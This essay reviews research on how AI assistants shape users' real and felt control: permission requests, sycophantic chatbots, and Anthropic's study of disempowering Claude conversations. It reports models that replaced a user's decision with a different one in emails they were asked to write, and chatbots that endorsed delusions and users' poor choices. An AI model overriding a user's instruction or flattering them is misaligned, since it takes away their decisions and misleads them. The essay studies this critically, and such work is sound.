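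The clearest loss of control was among the 11 people, 18% of the full group, who sent a letter suspending the investment and still said they wanted to cancel it. Another 34 sent the letter and then said they wanted to suspend the investment, so we can't conclude that all 45 lost control of their decision. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and liked the idea, while others may have adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done. Even among people whose assistant obeyed, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so many had never been firmly committed to cancelling. The stakes were also imaginary, and people may read more carefully when the money is theirs.

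The assistant in that experiment followed a script, but real models have behaved in similar ways. In another test in the same paper, six models talked a company founder, played by a computer program, through concerns about a plan to sell shares to the public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 attempts produced the requested email. In 36, the model's email replaced the decision with a pause or delay, and in 45 the model wrote no email. The researcher had designed the conversation to create such a conflict, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday use. Newer models have also since replaced most of those tested.

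Users approve most of what agents ask to do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of these users are programmers, who are probably better than most people at judging such requests. For the general public, the closest evidence comes from phone apps. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

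A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve requests blindly, since most requests may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 5 would do something the user doesn't want. A careful user might refuse those 5 and 2 harmless ones. A careless user who refuses 7 at random would stop, on average, only 0.35 of the 5 bad ones. Both users accept 93% of requests and may feel that nothing happens without their permission, but only the careful user has much control over which actions go ahead. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how often people refuse bad requests with how often they refuse good ones.

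To give informed approval, the user needs to know what the action will do, not just what it is called. "Send the letter to your investors?" is a poor request if the letter no longer says what the user asked for. *When History Overrides Intent* recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure from an instruction separately from the document and ask for explicit approval of it, for example by showing the requested and actual decisions together. It also makes the system responsible for spotting such changes, because users who have to check every line lose much of the benefit of delegating. The user also needs to know whether the action can be undone and what will happen if they refuse.

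An assistant that misunderstands an instruction, or means to depart from it, may not disclose the difference. A separate program could compare the instruction with the result, but it may also make mistakes. Extra questions also discourage people from finishing. When the assistant in the experiment asked whether participants wanted to hear its opinion before it wrote the letter, only 61% sent one, compared with 88% when it wrote the letter immediately. Some of those who didn't send a letter may have benefited from thinking again. But a company that judges its agent by completed tasks would see a worse product, and would have a reason to ask fewer questions or make them easier to answer without thinking.

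### When people notice that they have less control

Didion and colleagues cite a finding that heavy assistance can lower felt control, and there is a parallel in email writing. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that reads an incoming email, asks the user a few multiple-choice questions about it, and writes a reply from the answers. Twelve Japanese participants answered six emails this way, six by writing their own instructions to an AI system, and six without AI.

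With the questions, participants worked faster and were more satisfied than with either alternative. They also felt less in control of the content, and less as though they had written the reply themselves. They could add their own answers to the menu and edit the draft before sending it, so they still decided what to send. Other people rated the replies better than those written without AI. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the differences in felt control were consistent across participants.

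This is a problem for the argument that optimizing for satisfaction creates felt control. If a company had tested these three ways of writing email and kept the one with the highest satisfaction, it would have chosen the one that made people feel least in control. Participants apparently cared more about saving effort on a formal reply than about feeling like its author. In the placebo-slider study, by contrast, people were browsing for pleasure, and their felt control rose and fell with their satisfaction. Optimizing for satisfaction may therefore raise felt control in some products and lower it in others, depending on what people want from them.

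It is also unclear whether the participants' feelings were accurate, because Miura and colleagues did not test how much the replies would have changed if people had wanted to say something different. People may have felt less control while keeping nearly as much as before, provided the questions covered everything that mattered. But the drop in felt control was a useful warning if the questions left out what a person most wanted to say.

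These findings fit together if people judge their control largely by how much they do themselves. Participants in the cover-letter study thought they had more control than they would with ChatGPT, because the suggestions were short and they still had to do the writing. People who answered multiple-choice questions and received a complete email felt they had less. On this reading, people will tend to notice when a system openly takes over a whole task, but a system that contributes a sentence at a time can have a large influence without seeming to. The puzzle study is a partial exception, since people who had set the timer did not report feeling less in control when the AI moved the blocks.

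An experiment could test this explanation by independently varying how much of a text people type and how strongly the assistant steers its content. If felt control depended on the amount of typing but not on the steering, companies could widen the gap between felt and actual control without fake buttons, by keeping users busy with small, real choices while the assistant made the important ones.

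## Does agreement from a chatbot make people feel in charge?

A chatbot can also leave the important choices to the user and agree with what the user decides. Researchers call it sycophancy when a system agrees with, flatters or validates someone more than the facts warrant. Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister asks a chatbot whether he is right to stay away from her birthday party, and blames the quarrel on her disrespect. The chatbot accepts his account, adds two reasons for staying away and offers to write the message. He chose the subject, the interpretation and the conclusion, so he seems to have been in charge throughout. But if he wants to end the quarrel, he also needed to hear how his sister would take his absence, and the chatbot didn't mention it.

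In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay on why people choose agreeable chatbots, Lee (2026) compares deciding with such a chatbot to deciding with a mirror, because the decision feels like the person's own but they have only seen their own thoughts reflected. Lee cites a Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44.1% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how often the AI had merely agreed with them.

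By the counterfactual test, agreement has not reduced the man's actual control, because his sister would still respond if he went to the party. But like the user of a switch with crossed wires, he doesn't know which choice leads to the outcome he wants. If agreement makes him feel more in control, his control gap widens, and he also becomes less likely to get what he wants. Researchers have studied the effect of agreement on people's judgement much more than its effect on felt control.

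### How often chatbots agree when people would not

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 models with human judgements. Their summary says the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as 49 percent more likely. The figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and Cheng and colleagues chart each model by its difference from that figure. The average difference was 48, which puts the models at about 87%, whereas a 48% increase would put them at only about 58%.

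The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault in a dispute. Readers had blamed the poster in all of them, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time. For statements describing problematic acts, including deception and forging a signature, the rate was 47%. These rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side. For general advice, the typical model took a side in only about 885 of 3,027 replies, so users hear outright endorsement in far fewer than 87% of replies. Newer models may behave differently.

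A user learns little from a chatbot's agreement if the chatbot agrees almost regardless of the facts. Suppose half of people's plans are good, and a chatbot endorses 95% of the good ones and 51% of the bad ones. The 51% comes from the Reddit posts, and the other figures in this example are invented. The chatbot's endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 65%. Endorsement from a friend who endorsed 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones would raise it to 90%. A user who trusted the chatbot's approval as much as the friend's would be badly overconfident.

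### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted. They then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or sided with the readers. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

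| What people rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which is what the man with the angry sister was missing. Yet people often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser more objective.

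These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people that compared agreement with an impartial reply. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If that is common, an impartial chatbot may not correct people much either, and they would need to hear the case against their view.

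By Lee's account of a 2026 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Braeden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. The study didn't include an impartial chatbot. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The default chatbot's effects resembled those of the validating one, so ordinary users may already be getting something close to the agreeable version. Lee gives no effect sizes, and points out that feeling one has learned something, or writing at length, doesn't show that a decision was better.

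### Agreement over three weeks

The five preregistered studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 3,075 American adults, follow the effects for longer. In the first, 228 people said what kinds of support they would want from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or an impartial chatbot. They rated the agreeing one higher on those same two kinds of support (by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations) and on certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about next steps (by 0.39). They did not think it gave better information.

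In the third study, with 592 participants, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. If they then skip talking to that person, they miss a second chance to be corrected, after the chatbot failed to correct them. The researchers did not check whether anyone skipped that conversation.

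In the fourth study, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions over three weeks with an agreeing, impartial or challenging chatbot, or had no sessions. The sessions were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the agreeing chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. In the month-long British trial of friendly AI, by contrast, friendliness lost much of its appeal.

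People with the agreeing chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with the impartial one, though they felt more certain than people with the challenging one. This weakens the idea that agreement makes people feel in charge of their decisions, because that feeling should show up as confidence in their own judgement. People with the agreeing chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and were a little less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the impartial chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

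In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another style to say that it gave the most useful advice. People can feel understood without feeling in control, as an employee might with a boss who makes all the decisions.

### Open flattery and quiet agreement

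Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested separately the effects of what a chatbot says and how it says it. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two gave both sides throughout. The other two asked for the user's opinion and then supported it, giving enthusiasts only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. One chatbot of each kind praised the user, and the other kept to a plain, professional tone. People then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, out of 7.

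| Tone | Takes the user's side | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Plain | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement therefore seemed more genuine without compliments than with them. Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust when combined with flattery and raises it when the tone is plain. Their evidence about trust is indirect, because they found this pattern in authenticity and used a statistical model to connect authenticity with trust. The same kind of analysis linked compliments to more trust through a sense of human contact, so the overall effect on trust of chatbots that both flatter and agree is unclear. Participants also saw little difference between the tones, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the plain ones 4.81.

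In 26 comments written afterwards, users of the complimentary, agreeing chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a 26-year-old who had talked to the plain, agreeing version didn't think its programming explained the agreement: "I think I was making good points". He did have control in one sense, because his opinion determined what the chatbot argued, but he wrongly credited the quality of his arguments. The chatbot would have given any opinion the same support. A handful of such comments can't show how common this mistake is, but they come closer than any of the ratings to the feeling of leading that critics describe.

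In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people often recognize excessive flattery, but that quiet shifts of opinion are much harder to detect. This is plausible, but the experiment compared how authentic the chatbots seemed, not how often people in each group noticed that the chatbot had changed sides. It also found no significant overall change in attitudes. In an exploratory comparison of people who already had a view, 72.9% of those with the plain, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, versus 57.1% of those with the plain, balanced one.

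Other experiments suggest that praise and one-sided information have different effects. Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political issues such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. They measured people's views and certainty before and after, and in one experiment they compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot and think well of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their views more extreme, according to Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-sounding style had no effect on whether people thought they were in the right. A developer who responded to complaints about flattery by removing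 the compliments could therefore leave in the one-sided information, which has more influence on people's views, and make it more believable.

### When the agreement is deserved

A chatbot is often right to agree. Someone who has saved a year's salary, found a better job and still hesitates to resign may gain control by hearing that the plan is sound. Support can also help when there is no decision to make. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users valued its validation as therapeutic and connected it to principles of psychotherapy. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concerns, for example that feedback is meaningless if the chatbot would validate any position. Some people lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery.

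To answer this objection, researchers need to tell deserved agreement from undeserved. When a question has a right answer, they can count how often a model abandons it to side with the user. For personal disputes, Cheng and colleagues used Reddit readers' votes and checked that paid online workers gave similar judgements. These judgements cover the study's imagined disputes but not its real conflicts, in which the chatbot may have affirmed some people who were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, but did not establish that any particular participant was wrong. Sun and Wang's question about self-driving cars has no agreed answer, so the chatbots that sided with users were one-sided but not necessarily mistaken.

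Ye and colleagues describe another standard, which Atwell and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under it, a model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's view than a rational reasoner would after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a model puts a café's chance of surviving its first year at 40%. The owner then mentions a signed contract to supply a nearby office, which should raise the estimate to 55%. If the model raises it to 80%, 15 points of the change are warranted and 25 are sycophancy. The method works without a known outcome, but somebody still has to decide how much the contract should count.

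Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% considered it a significant problem. They broadly agreed that favouring a user's opinion through selective framing is sycophantic, but were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. Tests based on different definitions can produce conflicting results. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in one test and the least in another.

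Control depends on the person's own goal, which none of these standards uses. Cheng and colleagues treat a wish to repair the relationship as the better result. It probably is for most people who have fallen out with a friend, but someone trying to leave an abusive partner may gain control by apologizing less.

### The missing measurement

As reported, none of the four main sets of experiments measured whether people felt in control. The link from a chatbot's agreement to that feeling is inferred from other measures, each of which is incomplete.

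| Experiments | Closest measure to felt control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right | Whether the person can change the situation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Confidence and clarity about next steps | Whether those steps would work |
| Hall and Hart, described by Lee | Feeling that one has learned something | Who led the conversation |
| Sun and Wang | Anger and fault-finding | Whether calm users feel in control |

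Sun and Wang's measure, reactance, has the strongest theory behind it. Reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to think or act as they like. It was lower with the agreeing chatbots (2.09) than with the balanced ones (2.75). Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) similarly reports research from the University of Michigan in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. If disagreement feels like a threat to control, agreement should at least protect the feeling of control. But the scale measures whether people felt irritated or looked for flaws, and a chatbot that keeps listing pros and cons they didn't ask for may also irritate them.

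Trust is also a poor guide to whether people feel in charge. In Pyae's survey of chatbot users, trust and the habit of checking and correcting answers together explained only 14% of the differences in perceived control. So an agreeable chatbot could raise trust considerably without making people feel much more in charge.

Agreement might even make people feel less in control of the outcome. If the chatbot tells the man that his sister caused the quarrel, he may feel certain that he is right and conclude that only she can end it. If he accepted part of the blame, he would have something to fix. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to repair relationships would fit this reading too.

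Researchers should therefore ask separately about control over the conversation and control over the result. People do pay attention to control over the conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a 2026 interview study, participants deliberately steered the topics even when they thought the chatbot was pushing the conversation forward, and 11 of the 22 systematically tested what it could do.

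A simple experiment could test whether people feel more in control when a chatbot agrees with them than when it gives them the same advice first. Participants would privately record which of two plans they preferred, and the chatbot would recommend that plan to all of them for the same reasons. It would make the recommendation first to half of them, and wait for the other half to state their preference before agreeing. If the people who spoke first felt more in control, the order alone would have caused the difference, because the advice was the same.

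Testing whether people feel more in control than they are requires a task with measurable results, such as running a simulated shop. Researchers could give half the participants a misleading sales report, so that most of that half start with a bad plan, and then randomly assign everyone to an agreeing, impartial or challenging chatbot. Before seeing the results, participants would estimate their chance of making a profit under their chosen plan and under the alternative. Researchers would then run the simulation many times with each plan to find the true chances.

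For example, someone might expect a 70% chance of success with their own plan and 40% with the other, when the true figures are 35% and 60%. They believe choosing their own plan adds 30 points to their chance of success, but it subtracts 25, so their estimate is off by 55 points. If critics are right, agreement from a chatbot should increase how much people think their choice improves their chances, for bad plans as well as good ones, and fewer people should abandon a bad plan. If agreement only makes people feel that they led the conversation, the critics are wrong about its effect on perceived control over results, though it could still leave people with a worse plan.

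Both experiments should compare plain agreement with flattery, since users may discount praise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure validated with 877 people who read conversations and rated the chatbot. Researchers could use it to check that readers see the intended difference between the chatbots. The scale might miss quiet agreement for the same reason users do, so researchers should also count the facts each chatbot left out. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the smaller effects Ibrahim and colleagues found, would take about 400 people in each group.

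## Do users approve of conversations that weaken their control?

In the experiments on agreement, researchers designed the chatbots and sometimes the disputes, so the results can't show how often ordinary use weakens people's control, or how people rate it when it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, studied both questions using real conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team found that conversations with the potential to undermine users' judgement got more approval than average. But many of these users had asked Claude to decide for them, so they may have been glad to give up control and may never have felt in charge.

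### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It could pressure them into putting the economy ahead of wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

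Disempowerment in this sense differs from a loss of actual control. Prisoners who understand their circumstances and act on their own values are empowered, even though their choices change little about their lives. Someone with false beliefs may have plenty of influence over events but use it badly, like the user of the cross-wired switch. Deferring to someone else is disempowering only if it leads to one of the three distortions.

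A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make these distortions more likely. A doctor's visit also has this potential, because the doctor controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their illness, but a good doctor does not harm the patient's interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actualized only when the user wrote something in the same conversation that indicated it had happened, such as that they had sent a message Claude drafted and wished they hadn't.

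### How often it happened

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which users had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what happened in them, and software grouped and summarized these descriptions so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. The table combines figures from the study with the rates of severe potential in Anthropic's summary of it.

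| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.48% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to say what is right | 0.048% | 0.53% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.017% | 0.88% |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Personal topics carried much more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was less than 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

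The severe rates are so low that classification errors could account for much of them, as a reader noted in a comment on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1% of the conversations it read, that would produce about 1,100 false cases, and the study found only about 1,140. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a sample that small would usually miss an error that affects one in a hundred conversations. Other errors would make the rates too low, since the first model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. The differences between topics are more reliable than the severe rates, because errors would have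 to be many times more common in conversations about relationships to explain them.

The researchers left out coding help because they considered it low-stakes for a person's values. As a result, the study can't detect some losses of control, such as when a user approves a script they can't read. It also covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a user becomes more dependent over several months.

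### What happened in these conversations

Conversations that could distort beliefs usually involved sycophancy. Users presented a theory, Claude endorsed it in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED", and users built on the endorsement. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, while others believed they were prophets or had solved famous problems in physics. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, such as whether a glance or a late reply meant love. Claude agreed too readily or sounded too sure much more often than it made up information. In most of these conversations, the beliefs escalated and became more elaborate.

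In conversations about value judgements, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict. In conversations about actions, Claude often wrote the whole script. In one group of these, users asked for nearly every message they sent to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users seldom objected to the verdicts or the scripts, though they objected somewhat more often about actions. Most of these conversations did not escalate, but users kept coming back for the next instruction. Oberman concludes that testing before launch whether any single answer could do much harm would miss this kind of risk.

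### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it was not simply due to users giving more generous ratings when they talked about personal matters.

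Users who handed over significant decisions were more approving than average, which is useful evidence about Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval. But no one knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them, so the study doesn't show how much of their approval came from deferring. People who ask for a script may also be pleased because the script is good.

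The date of the ratings could also bias the comparison. The overall approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the flagged interactions also became more common. If they were twice as common from June 2025 as before, and users rated them the same as other interactions in the same month, their approval rate would still be about 80.7%, nearly one point above the baseline. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this bias.

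The classifier may also have misclassified warmth as influence. If it tended to flag enthusiastic replies, and users like enthusiasm, flagged interactions would get higher ratings even if users didn't care who made the decision. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may differ from everyone else. The result is still plausible, but it is only a correlation. Sharma and colleagues conclude more cautiously that if users had noticed and disliked this kind of influence, their ratings should have shown it.

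### Which losses users notice

The ratings were very different when there were signs that harm had occurred. Interactions in which users had come to believe something false still got more approval than the baseline, but approval fell well below it when users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement they later rejected.

A natural explanation is that people discover bad actions sooner than false beliefs. Someone who sends a cold message that Claude wrote may get an angry reply within the hour. In the December sample, users in this position said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition, and some reported that the other person had blocked them. A false belief may never be tested this way. A man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him can interpret their friendliness as part of the plot. Most users who had adopted false beliefs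 kept believing them, even after some had ended relationships or lost money.

However, the definitions guarantee much of this contrast. The classifier counted an action as actualized disempowerment only if the user had acted on Claude's influence and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action wasn't really their own. Such users will tend to give a thumbs-down. Beliefs could count without any regret, for example if the user said Claude had opened their eyes, and people who say that will tend to give a thumbs-up. So the ratings show that users who notice they have acted against their values complain, but not that users usually notice.

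The counts have the same limitation. The researchers found signs of actualized belief distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actualized action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. The second figure leaves out any user who sent a message, regretted it and never told Claude. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgements in that sample and had no confirmed example to test the classifier on, so the low ratings for that category are weak evidence.

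To learn which losses people notice, researchers would need to follow up with everyone who took Claude's advice. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote, 200 of them regret it, and 20 return to the same conversation to say so. The study's method would find only those 20, and the other 180 would probably have given their ratings before they knew how things turned out.

### A test with a preference model

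Users' ratings affect an assistant's behaviour only if they influence its training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They used one about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with a message that could prompt a disempowering answer, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

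Next, the researchers picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from sets of up to 32. Choosing from more answers optimizes harder for what the model prefers. For comparison, they did the same with two artificial models, one that always picked disempowering answers when it could and one that always avoided them. Selecting with the real preference model did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

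This null result is better news than the users' ratings would suggest, since a model that had only learned to predict thumbs-up should have favoured the disempowering answers. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have partly offset that preference. But the null result also means that the preference model gave little protection. The test's prompts were artificial, and Opus sometimes classified similar answers differently, which would tend to hide a real effect. Choosing the best of 32 answers also applies much weaker optimization than a full training run.

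The researchers printed four examples in which the preference model favoured the disempowering answer. In one, a tired, hungry user with a deadline asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to stop working, eat and then write for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The first answer scored 0.838 and the second −0.139. By the usual formula, that difference means people would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

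Both answers gave the same main advice, so the gentler one gave the user little extra actual control. It mostly offered a greater feeling of control, by handing back a decision the user could have made anyway. The preference model still scored it lower, which suggests that people don't always reward that feeling. The model also scored the more directive answer higher in the other three examples. Because the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, the examples can't show what the model usually favours, but they do show that an answer can score well by openly taking charge.

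### Why the rate seemed to rise

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common among the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025. Signs of actualized belief distortion also rose, to about 1% of interactions in August, and then partly declined.

Several things could explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rate rose fastest, but the rate climbed over several months rather than jumping when the new models arrived. Users also rated more conversations about personal topics, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more people in distress may have started giving feedback. Signs of user vulnerability increased more than any other risk factor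 the study tracked.

The rate can also rise without any increase in potentially disempowering conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If better models cut the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%. The same could happen within a single topic if Claude made fewer mistakes on it.

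Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference by checking whether topics became more popular in the months when disempowerment potential within them was higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But any two quantities that both rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, so these figures add little to the evidence from the ratings. The researchers warn that they can't rule out other explanations.

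Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, and if the increase in disempowerment potential is real, growing delegation by users is a more likely cause than growing flattery. A model that flatters less may still write every message for a user who asks it to. According to a passage quoted on a blog by Willison (2026), a later Anthropic study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After adding training data on relationship guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy on that subject in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, which supports its claim of a decline.

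### Relief at not having to decide

Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much control users felt they had, but the requests in many of the flagged conversations suggest that users were handing control to Claude. This seems at odds with the argument that optimization manufactures felt control, which would attribute the high ratings to Claude making users feel in charge while it shaped their beliefs and choices. The study's summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "what should I do", "tell me what to say" and "I can't think for myself". Some users asked whether they should shower or eat first. Others called Claude "Master" and asked permission to sleep. Anthropic describes such people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

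These users may have been satisfied because they no longer had to decide. If their sense of control fell along with their actual control, they may have had no illusion of control, and telling them how little they had wouldn't change their ratings because they already knew. Giving up the decision may also be reasonable. A father whose daughter is crying in the next room may want an instruction, and may be a better judge of what he needs than a system that asks him to reflect on his values. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

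But the number of people who asked for direction is weak evidence that users are happy to give up control, because the study looked for such people. Two of its three categories are defined by users handing over value judgements or decisions. Under the classifier's instructions, merely validating a user's existing values also does not count as distorting them. The value-judgement category would therefore usually leave out a user who judges his sister harshly and hears that he is right. Critics would expect people in this kind of conversation to feel in control without good reason.

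Claude did agree with the user in many cases of distorted belief, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. People who thought they were divine or had supernatural abilities probably felt they had more power over events than they did, and Claude's endorsement probably strengthened that feeling. People who thought a network of enemies was watching them were just as certain, but may have felt that others controlled their lives. Both groups could have been grateful for Claude's support, so high ratings for these conversations don't establish that users felt more in control.

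Deferring to a system can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice, most of it wrong, largely stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right, and felt more confident. Paying for accuracy partly corrected this. These participants had let the AI do the thinking but would have looked confident to an observer. The experiment measured how sure they were of their answers, but not whether they felt they had chosen those answers themselves.

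Many people say they don't want to surrender their judgement. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 91.9% of the answers about support in emotional distress described a supporting or collaborative role for the AI. This is consistent with the study of Claude, in which about 92% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had no more than mild potential to weaken the user's control. The people who hand over all their judgement may be an unusual minority, or they may be ordinary people who do so only when they are having a bad day.

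### Users who made the AI their servant

A small group of users treated Claude as a subordinate. Sharma and colleagues were looking for people who treated Claude as an authority, and grouped 539 flagged conversations by the kind of relationship. In the second most common kind, users required Claude to call them "Master" or act as a servant. The classifier had flagged these conversations by mistake, but the researchers suggest that they could still disempower people by inflating their sense of authority or control.

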